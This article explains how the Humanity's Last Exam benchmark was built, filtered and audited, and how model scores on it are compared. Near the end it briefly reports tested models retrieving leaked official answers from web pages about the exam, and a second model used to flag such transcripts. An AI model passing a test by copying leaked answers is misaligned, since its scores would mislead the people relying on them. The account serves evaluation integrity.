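# Humanity's Last Exam: how the AI benchmark was built, checked and scored

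## Why the exam was made and how its questions were chosen

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 academic questions for AI models, on subjects from category theory to Biblical Hebrew. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, ran the project with Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train AI models. They released the exam in January 2025. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, wanted a harder test because leading models were scoring close to full marks on popular tests, including one he had helped write. OpenAI and Google soon quoted HLE scores in reports on their own models. Researchers have since argued over how many of the official answers are wrong and how much a high score shows about expert-level AI.

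### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. HLE consists of closed-ended questions, which have one short answer that a marker can judge right or wrong. About three quarters are exact-match questions, where the model has to supply the answer itself. The rest are multiple-choice, with five or more options. The answer key is the set of official answers.

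Marking 2,500 answers by hand for every new model would be slow, and a plain text comparison would mark 0.5 wrong if the key had 1/2. The organizers therefore use a judge model, a language model that reads the tested model's final answer and decides whether it matches the key. The judge is OpenAI's o3-mini in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper on HLE by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. Each answer is marked either right or wrong, so a model gets no credit for admitting that it does not know. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* makes this point about HLE and most other benchmarks.

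Models train on text, much of it from the web, so a public question and its answer can end up in a later model's training data. To detect this, the organizers kept some questions private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it probably trained on the public ones.

### MMLU and its saturation

For years, benchmarks for language models had quickly become too easy. The best models passed the human score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks released in 2018, within a year. They passed it on SuperGLUE, its harder successor, in about the same time. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, took this as a sign that the existing tests were missing something. Models had by then trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but hardly any benchmark measured how much specialized knowledge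 they had learned.

The Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) benchmark has 15,908 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They cover 57 subjects, at levels from elementary mathematics to professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free sources online, such as practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam.

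GPT-3, at that time OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9%. Its smaller versions did no better than blind guessing, which gives 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert level at about 89.8%. Where a real exam had published results, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile (around 87% for the medical questions), and elsewhere they made their own estimates. The figure therefore represents a different strong candidate for each subject rather than one person taking the whole test.

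The 2020 paper that introduced MMLU described the benchmark as likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". It served as one for about four years. Anthropic's Claude models went from about 77% in 2023 to nearly 89% a year later, according to Reuters' *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024), and by January 2025 the best models were above 90%. MMLU was saturated, meaning that leading models scored too high for the benchmark to be useful in comparing them. They had reached the estimated expert level, and any further improvement would have to show up in the last ten points, some of which presumably belonged to questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Industry observers also worried, Reuters reported, that answers to common benchmarks had ended up in training data.

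### Hendrycks's reasons and the call for questions

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Hendrycks told Reuters that o1 had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks". He had co-written MMLU and a test of competition mathematics, and said of the two, "They're now crushed." CAIS and Scale AI published their call for questions on September 16, within days of the preview.

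Hendrycks has also traced the idea to a remark by Elon Musk. He recalls that Musk looked at the MMLU questions, remarked that they were undergraduate level, and said, "I want things that a world-class expert could do." The account appeared in a New York Times article of January 2025, which The Star reprinted as *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), and McKenna (2025) quotes it in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*. The story rests on Hendrycks's recollection. It is plausible enough, but the scores on MMLU would have been sufficient reason to make the exam without it.

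Hendrycks had disclosed ties to Musk and to Scale AI. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reports that he began advising Musk on safety for $1 a year when Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and that by November 2024 he was also advising Scale AI for $12 a year. By then, CAIS and Scale AI had worked together on evaluating models for a year. Hendrycks says he holds no equity from these roles, so his personal financial stake is trivial. The companies have larger interests, since xAI builds models that compete on HLE and Scale AI sells its services to developers of such models.

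The two organizers described the exam's purpose a little differently. Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* explains that existing tests had become too easy to show how far AI was from expert level. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) is concerned with distinguishing systems that can ace undergraduate exams from systems that can contribute to research. Scale AI also conceded in it that future systems would eventually surpass any fixed benchmark.

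The popular academic tests were too easy, but some other tests were still hard. On one version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, o1 scored around 21%. Some researchers concluded from such results that planning and abstract reasoning were better things to measure. Hendrycks replied that ARC's visual format made it less suitable for language models, and that HLE would also demand abstract reasoning. He thought the field lacked a test as broad as MMLU with far harder questions.

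To get such questions, the organizers offered money and co-authorship of the paper. Scale AI put up a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author, and those with more accepted questions would be listed higher. The organizers wanted people with advanced degrees or long technical experience, who may well have valued co-authorship more than $500. The deadline for prizes was November 1, 2024, but later questions could still earn co-authorship.

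### From 70,000 attempts to 3,000 questions

Contributors had to submit each question with its answer, a detailed written solution, the academic subject, and their name and institution. Reviewers could check the answer against the solution, and the name made the contributor accountable for the submission.

Most of the rules on content were meant to allow automatic marking and to stop models from looking up answers. The organizers banned open-ended questions and matters of taste, and wanted answers that other experts in the field would accept. Questions had to be original and hard to find by a quick search, although a professor could reuse an old exam question if it had never been public. The organizers also asked for question writers who were at least PhD students or had five years in a technical job, because questions by undergraduates had proved too easy in early trials. Their rule of thumb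 was that a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could even understand it.

Contributors also could not submit questions touching on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, or on virology, because some people consider weapons too dangerous a subject for AI to study. Trick questions were banned too. *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a contributor's account from Economist Writing Every Day, reports that the models could outperform PhDs in the relevant field on one question and do worse than third-graders on the next. This suggests that the ban on trick questions mattered because contributors who only wanted to beat the models could have targeted these blind spots and filled the exam with oddities that required little expert knowledge.

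The organizers next filtered the questions for difficulty by testing each one on leading models of 2024 before any human reviewer saw it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with two more versions of o1 for questions without images. An exact-match question went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question went forward if all but one failed.

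The rule for multiple-choice questions is looser to allow for lucky guesses. If six models know nothing about a question with five options and guess independently, the chance that at least one picks the right answer is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. Requiring every model to fail would therefore reject about three-quarters of good questions, while allowing one correct answer reduces the loss to about 34%. Real models make similar mistakes, so their guesses are not independent, but allowing one correct answer still reduces the loss. When a model got the right answer through bad reasoning, the organizers encouraged question writers to rework the question, for instance by changing the number of options.

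One contributor, writing for Economist Writing Every Day, called the requirement that every model fail "annoying". This writer had tried unusually tricky tables of regression results, but the top models read them quite well. The writer concluded that even models of the same tier give different answers, so anyone with an important question should ask several. That variety also makes it harder to write a question that defeats them all, because each added model is another chance for a correct answer.

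The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed, fewer than one for every five attempts. Some attempts were probably reworked versions of the same question, so the ratio doesn't measure exactly how often the models failed.

The low scores at release, all under 10%, were partly a result of this filtering, as Phan and colleagues later acknowledged in *Nature*. The models still scored above zero because their answers vary from one run to the next, and the organizers chose not to repeat the filtering until no question remained that a model could get right.

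A question with a wrong official answer could also pass the test against the models, because a model that answered it correctly would be marked wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers. Models would seldom match a wrong answer, so nearly all of those 2,100 would pass and make up about 16% of the 13,000 survivors. Their share would be larger if fewer sound questions passed, and only human review could remove the faulty ones.

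The reviewers held graduate degrees, such as a master's, a PhD or a law degree, and chose submissions to review from their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews against a standard rubric, and its author could revise it in response. The main aim was to help academics, most of whom had never written for a machine-marked test, produce questions with a single robust answer. This round produced about 6,000 candidates. In the second round, organizers and expert reviewers picked from the questions rated good or outstanding and approved each one individually. The instructions did not require reviewers to verify a whole solution if that would take more than five minutes.

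The organizers released the exam in January 2025 with about 3,000 questions, three times the minimum of 1,000 they had announced the previous September. They then invited the public to report faults, and the final set has 2,500 questions.

### What the set contains

The contributors came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries and were mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Their questions cover more than a hundred subjects, but 41% of the 2,500 are in mathematics, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Another 11% are in biology and medicine, 10% in computer science and AI, 9% in physics, 9% in the humanities and social sciences combined, 7% in chemistry, 4% in engineering and 9% in a mixed category. About 14% of the questions require the model to read an image as well as text, and 24% are multiple-choice.

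The organizers weighted the exam toward mathematics to test deep reasoning that carries over to other fields. It probably helped that mathematical answers are short and rarely open to dispute. As a result, a model that improves by ten points in mathematics raises its overall HLE score by about four points, while the same improvement across all the humanities and social sciences raises it by less than one.

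One published sample question is about a small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail. The bone is a sesamoid, meaning that it is embedded in a tendon, as the kneecap is. The question describes exactly where the bone sits, in the broad sheet of tendon through which a tail muscle attaches, and asks how many paired tendons it supports.

A model could define a sesamoid and describe what the muscle does without being able to give the count, which does not follow from general principles of anatomy. Somebody has to have looked, and the result, if it is in print at all, is in specialist literature that a quick search is unlikely to turn up. Marking the answer takes no knowledge of birds, since the number either matches the key or does not. However, only a few small numbers are plausible, so a guess will sometimes be right even though this counts as an exact-match question.

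Another sample question quotes the Hebrew text of Psalm 104:7 and asks for every closed syllable, meaning every syllable that ends in a consonant. A guess is very unlikely to succeed. The model has to follow the Tiberian tradition of pronunciation as recent scholars reconstruct it, and the question names four of them. Ordinary knowledge of Hebrew is not enough, because the division into syllables depends partly on how medieval readers pronounced a sign called the shewa. The evidence for that pronunciation includes manuscripts that transcribe the Hebrew. The judge model only has to compare the model's list with the official one. But the official list is one contributor's application of current scholarship to the verse, and a Hebraist who reads the same research differently could reject it.

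## Checking the answer key: how many answers are wrong

Some of HLE's official answers are wrong, and estimates of how many differ by a factor of about two. The organizers put the share at about 15% for the whole exam. An outside audit found wrong answers for 29% of the biology and chemistry questions, and a later recheck of the full set changed roughly a quarter of the questions it used for scoring. The checkers counted different things, so the gap between their figures is smaller than it looks.

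### How wrong answers got through

Confirming an answer in mathematics or biochemistry can mean redoing hours of the author's work, and reviewers were free to skip any check that would take more than five minutes. A clear question with a well-written but wrong solution could therefore get a high rating.

The official answer to one algebraic geometry question was a plausible-looking general formula in n, the number of dimensions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out the true values for small n, found that the formula did not match them, and replaced it with n(n+1)/2. Other errors were easier to spot. The answer key for a medical question located the damage causing a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, in the reticular formation. A neurologist would know that the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain.

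The difficulty filter made the problem worse because questions with wrong official answers were more likely to pass. Only 18.6% of all attempts passed. If nearly all attempts with wrong official answers passed, such answers were about 5.4 times as common among the questions that passed as among all attempts (1 divided by 0.186). As a hypothetical example, if 5% of all attempts had wrong official answers, 27% of the questions that passed would have them before any human review.

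This calculation overstates the effect because it treats every attempt as a separate question. A contributor with a sound question might rework it several times before the models failed to answer it, while a question with a wrong answer usually passed on the first attempt. If the 70,000 attempts came from 35,000 distinct questions, a 5% error rate would mean 1,750 faulty questions, or 13% of the 13,000 that passed.

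Contributors could earn prizes and co-authorship only with questions that the models could not answer, so they had a reason to look for obscure facts and unusual readings, where they were also more likely to make mistakes. A contributor who honestly believed a wrong answer would see all the models "fail" and take this as a sign that the question was hard.

### FutureHouse's audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the text-only biology and chemistry questions. The audit combined human review with AI analysis and compared the official answers with published literature. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It released the questions that passed its checks as a smaller set,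 HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

Metacelsus, commenting in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, an online thread about the audit, picks out a question that asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, element 118.

The clue is the year, because physicists in Dubna, Russia, first made oganesson in 2002. They produced an atom or two, which decayed within milliseconds. The argument for the official answer is that oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as helium, neon and the other noble gases. But chemists' calculations suggest that it would be a solid at room temperature and more reactive than the rest of the column, so it is probably neither noble nor a gas. There was also none of it on Earth for almost all of 2002. A chemist who took the question at face value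 would answer radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature.

Metacelsus thought that the question writers had gone for "gotchas" instead of depth, and this question fits that description well. The organizers had banned trick questions, but their filter favored questions that models failed, and a model that answered "radon" would have counted as failing.

### The organizers' own audits

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of the HLE paper. They had run two audits, each on a sample of 200 questions. The first looked for types of question that tended to be imprecise, such as those that were open-ended or depended on rounded numbers. The organizers removed or rewrote similar questions across the exam, then audited a new sample and found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. This is the share of sampled questions whose official answer the reviewers still rejected after the question's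 author had replied. They consider the rate in line with other well-known benchmarks.

A sample of 200 leaves a good deal of uncertainty. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.154 × 0.846 / 200), or about 5 percentage points. The rate for all 2,500 questions could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%, which is between 260 and 510 questions. (Oddly, 15.4% of 200 is 30.8 questions, so the organizers presumably left a few out or weighted them.)

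The organizers also had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the area FutureHouse had criticized. The disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The organizers consider the single-reviewer rule close to FutureHouse's method. If they are right, the flagging rule explains seven of the eleven points between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. Sampling error and differences between the two sets of questions could easily explain the other four.

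The rule has such a large effect because every extra reviewer is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose three reviewers check a correct answer, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. At least one will object 27% of the time, but a majority will object only about 3% of the time, so a one-dissenter rule tends to overcount errors. A rule that requires a majority tends to miss some errors. If the answer is wrong and each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing, at least one will object 94% of the time, but a majority will object only 65% of the time.

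The true share of wrong answers could be higher or lower than the 15.4% disagreement rate, because reviewers can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. The organizers describe cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that supported the official answer. Reviewers can also accept a wrong answer because its author defends it well.

Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and the organizers also say that some outside reviewers looked instead for a source that proved the answer outright. This is a fair objection, but only about a quarter of HLE is multiple-choice.

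The other argument is that some answers come from contributors' own research experience, which an outsider cannot look up. This has some merit, because much of what an experienced chemist knows is never published, and an exam limited to published facts would mostly reward good search. But the argument is strongest for questions the literature doesn't address, and FutureHouse was counting answers that conflicted with the literature. Unpublished results do sometimes overturn published ones, but a reader would need to see the evidence. The organizers had also told contributors that other experts in the field should accept the answer. If only the contributor can confirm an answer, no one else can tell whether it is a discovery or a mistake, and a model that gives the textbook answer is marked wrong either way.

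### Repairs to the original set

The organizers began correcting the questions and answers soon after the release in January 2025. They offered a bug bounty for reports of wrong answers and badly worded questions. They checked each report, consulting the question's author when necessary. They also recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. When a student found a fault, the student, the author and the organizers discussed it until they agreed.

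The HLE team also removed questions whose answers were too easy to look up. If a model answered a question correctly with web search but not without it, someone checked by hand whether the answer was easy to find. The models used for searching were versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar, according to Scale Labs. Some of the deleted questions were replaced from a backup pool. This step made HLE a better test of what models know without searching, but it didn't correct the answer key. It may have slightly raised the share of wrong answers, because the deleted questions had official answers that matched something on the web and so were probably more likely to be right.

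The exam shrank from about 3,000 questions to 2,700 in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), and then to the final 2,500. After FutureHouse's audit, the organizers kept this set fixed and started a separate version, HLE-Rolling, which they planned to update with corrections and new questions. The fixed set keeps its known errors, but scores from 2025 and 2026 still cover the same questions. Anyone comparing two HLE-Rolling scores has to know which edition each model was tested on.

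### Alibaba's recheck of all 2,500 questions

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and their colleagues at Alibaba published a check of the entire exam. Several of them work on Alibaba's Qwen models, which compete on HLE. Outside experts judged each question, its official answer and its written solution separately, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. In-house reviewers then made the decisions, accepting 668 questions unchanged.

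For questions that looked faulty but fixable, two outside groups independently proposed corrections, and in-house experts chose between them or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought reviewers could settle what was correct. It labeled the remaining 689 questions uncertain.

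About half of the 1,832 official answers outside the accepted group were valid. Many questions needed revision only because of gaps in the written solution, which HLE doesn't score. When the team found fault with an answer in the revised group, the answer was usually incorrect rather than vague or incomplete. The share of faulty answers that were incorrect ranged from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

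The team then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. In the table, "revised questions" are those where the team changed the question or the answer, not just the solution.

| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
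| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

These scores also give a rough count of the changed questions. If scores moved only on the revised questions, a model's gain on the whole set equals its gain on the revised questions multiplied by their share of the set. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 7.85 points overall and 30.13 on the revised questions, so the share is about 26%. The figure is the same for four of the other models, slightly higher for DeepSeek and slightly lower for Qwen. HLE has 2,158 text-only questions, so the team changed the wording or answer of roughly 560. Some of these changes only fixed notation, so fewer than 26% had a wrong answer. But the 689 uncertain questions probably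 include more wrong answers that no one has corrected.

After correction, most of the models did better on the revised questions than on the exam as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52% on them and 43% overall. The difficulty filter would produce this pattern, because an easy question could get into HLE only if its official answer was wrong. Another possible explanation is the team's use of AI models to suggest repairs. Although human experts had the final say, the new key may favor answers that models tend to give. Both effects could be present, and it is impossible to distinguish them from the scores alone.

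Some of the corrections are open to dispute. One concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The chance of acceptance is the second model's probability for that piece divided by the first's, capped at 1. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was slightly less than 1, because drafting and checking use different routines on the graphics chip, which round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the formula implies when the probabilities are identical. But an engineer who has run this test may well have seen a rate just under 1. The original answer is wrong only if the question is about the algorithm itself rather than about running it on real hardware.

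The corrections raised every model's score but didn't change the ranking, except to separate two models that had tied at 30%. They also lowered the models' measured calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, because a confident, correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions.

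### HLE-Diamond and FrontierMath

In September 2026 CAIS and Scale AI released their own version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. They cleaned and refined the original questions with input from research communities, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Of the 1,000 questions, 272 include images, about twice the proportion in HLE. Artificial Analysis used only text questions when it ran the original exam, and it warns against comparing scores on the two. On HLE-Diamond, it gives only the text to models that cannot read images, but still scores them on all 1,000 questions.

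Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80% on HLE-Diamond. This means at most about a fifth of the official answers can be wrong, unless the model made some of the same mistakes as the answer key or memorized them.

Other very hard benchmarks have had similar trouble. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, its set of advanced mathematics problems, and addressed errors in 42% of them. That is the share of problems that needed fixing, so it is more comparable to Alibaba's 26% than to the organizers' 15.4%. FrontierMath had these errors even though mathematical answers are easier to settle than most, which suggests that HLE's open call for questions was only part of its problem. Another part may be that fewer people can check the answers to harder questions.

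### The highest score a correct model can reach

If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 84.6%. Given the sampling error, that score could be anywhere from about 80% to 90%. It is also uncertain because some of the answers reviewers rejected may be right.

The argument over biology and chemistry has a fairly small effect on the ceiling because the two subjects make up only 18% of HLE. An error rate of 29% in them would lower a perfect model's score by 5.2 points, and a rate of 18% would lower it by 3.2. The same 29% rate in mathematics, by far the largest subject, would lower it by about 12.

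Wrong answers in the key also shrink the differences between good models. Suppose one model correctly answers 90% of the questions whose official answers are right, another answers 80%, and neither ever matches a wrong official answer. With 15.4% of the key wrong, they would score 76.1% and 67.7%, a gap of about 8.5 points instead of ten.

A score well above the ceiling would be suspicious. A model may occasionally make the same mistake as a question's author, but if it consistently matches the key's wrong answers, the key was probably in its training data.

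## Comparing scores: how fast models improved

In January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the whole exam, including questions with images, at 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%, which is not far below the highest score possible, about 85%, given the wrong answers in the key. But Fable 5.2 could search the web and run code, while o1 had no tools. The best scores without tools on the same exam are between 55% and 59%.

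### The record since January 2025

| Date | Model | Questions | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | Full set | 2.7% | – |
| January 2025 | o1 | Full set | 8.0% | – |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | Text only | 13.4% | – |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | Early version | – | 26% |
| April 2025 | Top of Scale AI's leaderboard | 2,700-question version | 18.8% | – |
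| Mid-2025 | Grok 4 | Part of the set | – | 29%* |
| End of 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Text only | 40% | – |
| End of 2025 | Sup AI ensemble | Part of the set | – | 52%* |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Full set | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Full set | 59.0% | – |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond | 68% | – |
| November 2026 | Top of Scale AI's leaderboard | Full set | 54.8% | – |
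| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Full set | – | 74.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | HLE-Diamond | 80% | – |

*These systems probably searched the web, since some of their answers cite web pages.

The first three scores are from Phan and colleagues. The two leaderboard entries are the top scores Scale AI measured on the preview version and on the final set. The scores for Grok 4 and the Sup AI ensemble, which combines several models' answers, come from a collection of results at Stanford's AIMS Lab. Anthropic tested its own models on the original exam. It reports the 74.2% in *Claude Fable 5.2*, and its 59.0% for Fable 5 appears in Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*.

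Without tools, the best score rose by about 51 points in the 17 months to June 2026, or three points a month. With tools, it rose by 48 points in 21 months, from a higher starting point.

HLE-Diamond has a much shorter record. Artificial Analysis (2026) published its first results in late October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 37%. Three weeks later, Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 80%, 20 points more than Fable 5.1.

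### The forecast of 50% by the end of 2025

Phan and colleagues wrote in the HLE paper that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Whether models did so depends on whether scores achieved with tools count, which the paper did not specify.

For models without tools, the forecast was a few months early. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, answered 40% of the text-only questions correctly in Alibaba's tests. Its score in the Stanford collection was 46%, still below 50%, and it may have had help from web search there. Claude Mythos Preview passed 50% without tools in the first half of 2026.

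The forecast was about right for models with tools. The Sup AI ensemble, which used models from late 2025, scored 52%. This is fairly weak support for the forecast, because the collection covers only 1,792 of the 2,500 questions and has results for only 39% of the possible model-question pairs. The ensemble and the single models may therefore have been tested on different questions.

The word "plausibly" made this a weak prediction. But expecting a rise from 8% to 50% within a year would have sounded bold at the time, and it turned out to be a good guess.

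### Why the first scores were near zero

The low scores of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are a poor measure of how much they knew, because of the difficulty filter. A model that reliably knew the answers to 30% of the submitted questions and had no idea about the rest would score zero after filtering. A model with a 30% chance on every question would still score about 30%, because failing a question once would not make it less likely to succeed the next time. Real models are somewhere in between, and their scores of 3% to 8% suggest that they were closer to the first case.

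Some models scored lower than they would have by guessing. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed on those and left the rest blank would score up to 4.8% on average. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that. The filter had favored questions with a wrong option that these models tended to choose. Grok 2 wasn't used in the filter but scored only 3.0%, presumably because models tend to choose the same wrong options.

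The filter also exaggerates some of the early progress. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%. The organizers had removed questions that o1 could answer but not those that o3-mini could, so part of the gap may come from the filter. Phan and colleagues warned against reading much into small changes near zero. The problem is smaller for the 2026 models, which can be compared fairly with one another because none of them was used in the filter.

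### What to check before comparing two scores

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% in Anthropic's tests and 68% in Artificial Analysis's. The scores are close only by coincidence, because Anthropic used the original exam and gave the model tools, while Artificial Analysis used HLE-Diamond without tools. Such differences can change which of two models scores higher. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by four points on HLE-Diamond, but in Anthropic's results on the original exam with tools, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 65.6%.

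A comparison of scores should start with the version of the question set used. According to Scale Labs, models scored about the same on the 2,500-question version as on the earlier 2,700-question one. HLE-Rolling scores are harder to compare. For the September 2026 edition, CAIS replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set, which would tend to lower scores, and made corrections, which would tend to raise them. Artificial Analysis has another variant, HLE-MultiChoice, which contains only text-based multiple-choice questions and lets the model decline to answer.

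Leaving out the questions with images made little difference to the first models' scores. For example, o1 scored 8.0% on the full set and 7.8% on the text-only questions. Leaving them out could matter more for a model that is much better at reading than at interpreting diagrams.

Tools added about eight points to Claude Mythos Preview's score. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on Anthropic's model card, the model could search the web, run code and use up to 3 million tokens (fragments of words). Another developer might report a score "with tools" after allowing only a few searches. Even without tools, developers can let a model reason for longer. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, which includes HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much.

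The number of attempts can matter even more. Artificial Analysis allows one attempt per question, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. If another tester counted a question as solved when any of three independent attempts was right, a model with a 40% chance of success on each attempt would score about 78% (1 − 0.6³). Combining answers in an ensemble also seems to help, even though the ensemble has no access to the answer key. The Sup AI ensemble scored six points more than Gemini 3 Pro, the best single model in the Stanford collection.

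The judge model makes a smaller difference. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for another answer, but comparing two answers can take some skill. In one case, the official answer was a formula in cosines and the tested model's answer was a ratio of cotangents. The judge had to apply a half-angle identity to establish that they were equal, and a weaker judge could have marked the answer wrong.

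In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced GPT-4o, its judge for HLE, with GPT-5.6 Luna and changed the judges for two other tests. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7. The index averages several tests, so the effect on HLE alone could have been larger.

Scores also depend on who ran the test. Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5 without tools is 59.0%, but Tokenfeed's *Claude Fable 5 arrives atop every benchmark it was tested on* gives 53%, from a run that cost about $2,200. One possible reason is Fable 5's safeguards, which block some requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of HLE, so a run with the safeguards on could score lower than one without them. The judge or the effort setting could also explain some of the gap. Developers have an interest in choosing favorable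 conditions, so independent scores are better for comparing models from different companies.

### Sampling error

Even under identical conditions, a score depends partly on which questions happened to be included in the exam. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. This is about 2 percentage points for a score of 50% on 2,500 questions, and about 3 for a score of 68% on the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond.

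Scale AI's rankings take this into account by counting one model as better than another only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. In late November 2026, the leading model was clearly ahead at 54.8%. The next five scored between 44.3% and 46.5% and all tied for second place.

Claude Opus 5.5's four-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond is less certain. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would be √(2.9² + 3.0²), or about 4.2 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

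In fact, both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. Questions that both got right or both got wrong do not affect the difference. Suppose their results differed on 200 of the 1,000 questions, with Opus right on 120 and Astra on 80. The margin on the difference would then be about 2.8 points, so a four-point lead would be hard to explain by chance. This calculation requires each model's answers to the individual questions, not just the published percentages.

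Both models scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, so the whole gap comes from the knowledge half, where Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%. That eight-point difference on 500 questions is larger than the margin of about 6 points, even if the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated. Opus probably knows more of what HLE-Diamond asks about, but there is no sign that it reasons better.

### Leaked answers

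The held-out set was meant to show whether a model had trained on the public answers. If a model scored 55% on the public questions and 45% on 500 private ones, for example, the gap would be about twice the margin of error. But Scale Labs does not report any scores on the held-out set, so outsiders have no good way to tell how many of a model's correct answers on the public set, if any, were memorized.

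Search creates a second problem, which affects only tests with tools. One HLE question concerns a traditional Japanese incense game in which each of 52 patterns corresponds to a chapter of *The Tale of Genji*. Looking up the right pattern in a table is legitimate research, although it shows less knowledge than answering from memory. But finding the official answer on a page about HLE is cheating, even if accidental. The Stanford collection, for example, withholds the questions but shows some official answers next to models' responses, which often restate much of the question.

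When testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss HLE. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the transcripts and flagged any in which the model seemed to have retrieved an answer from such a source, and Anthropic marked the answers in confirmed cases wrong. This should catch the obvious leaks, but it will miss an answer copied from an unlisted page if the reviewing model fails to recognize it. Developers with different blocklists may also get different scores from equally good models.

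### Calibration error

HLE also measures how closely models' confidence matches their accuracy. Models give a confidence score from 0% to 100% with each answer.

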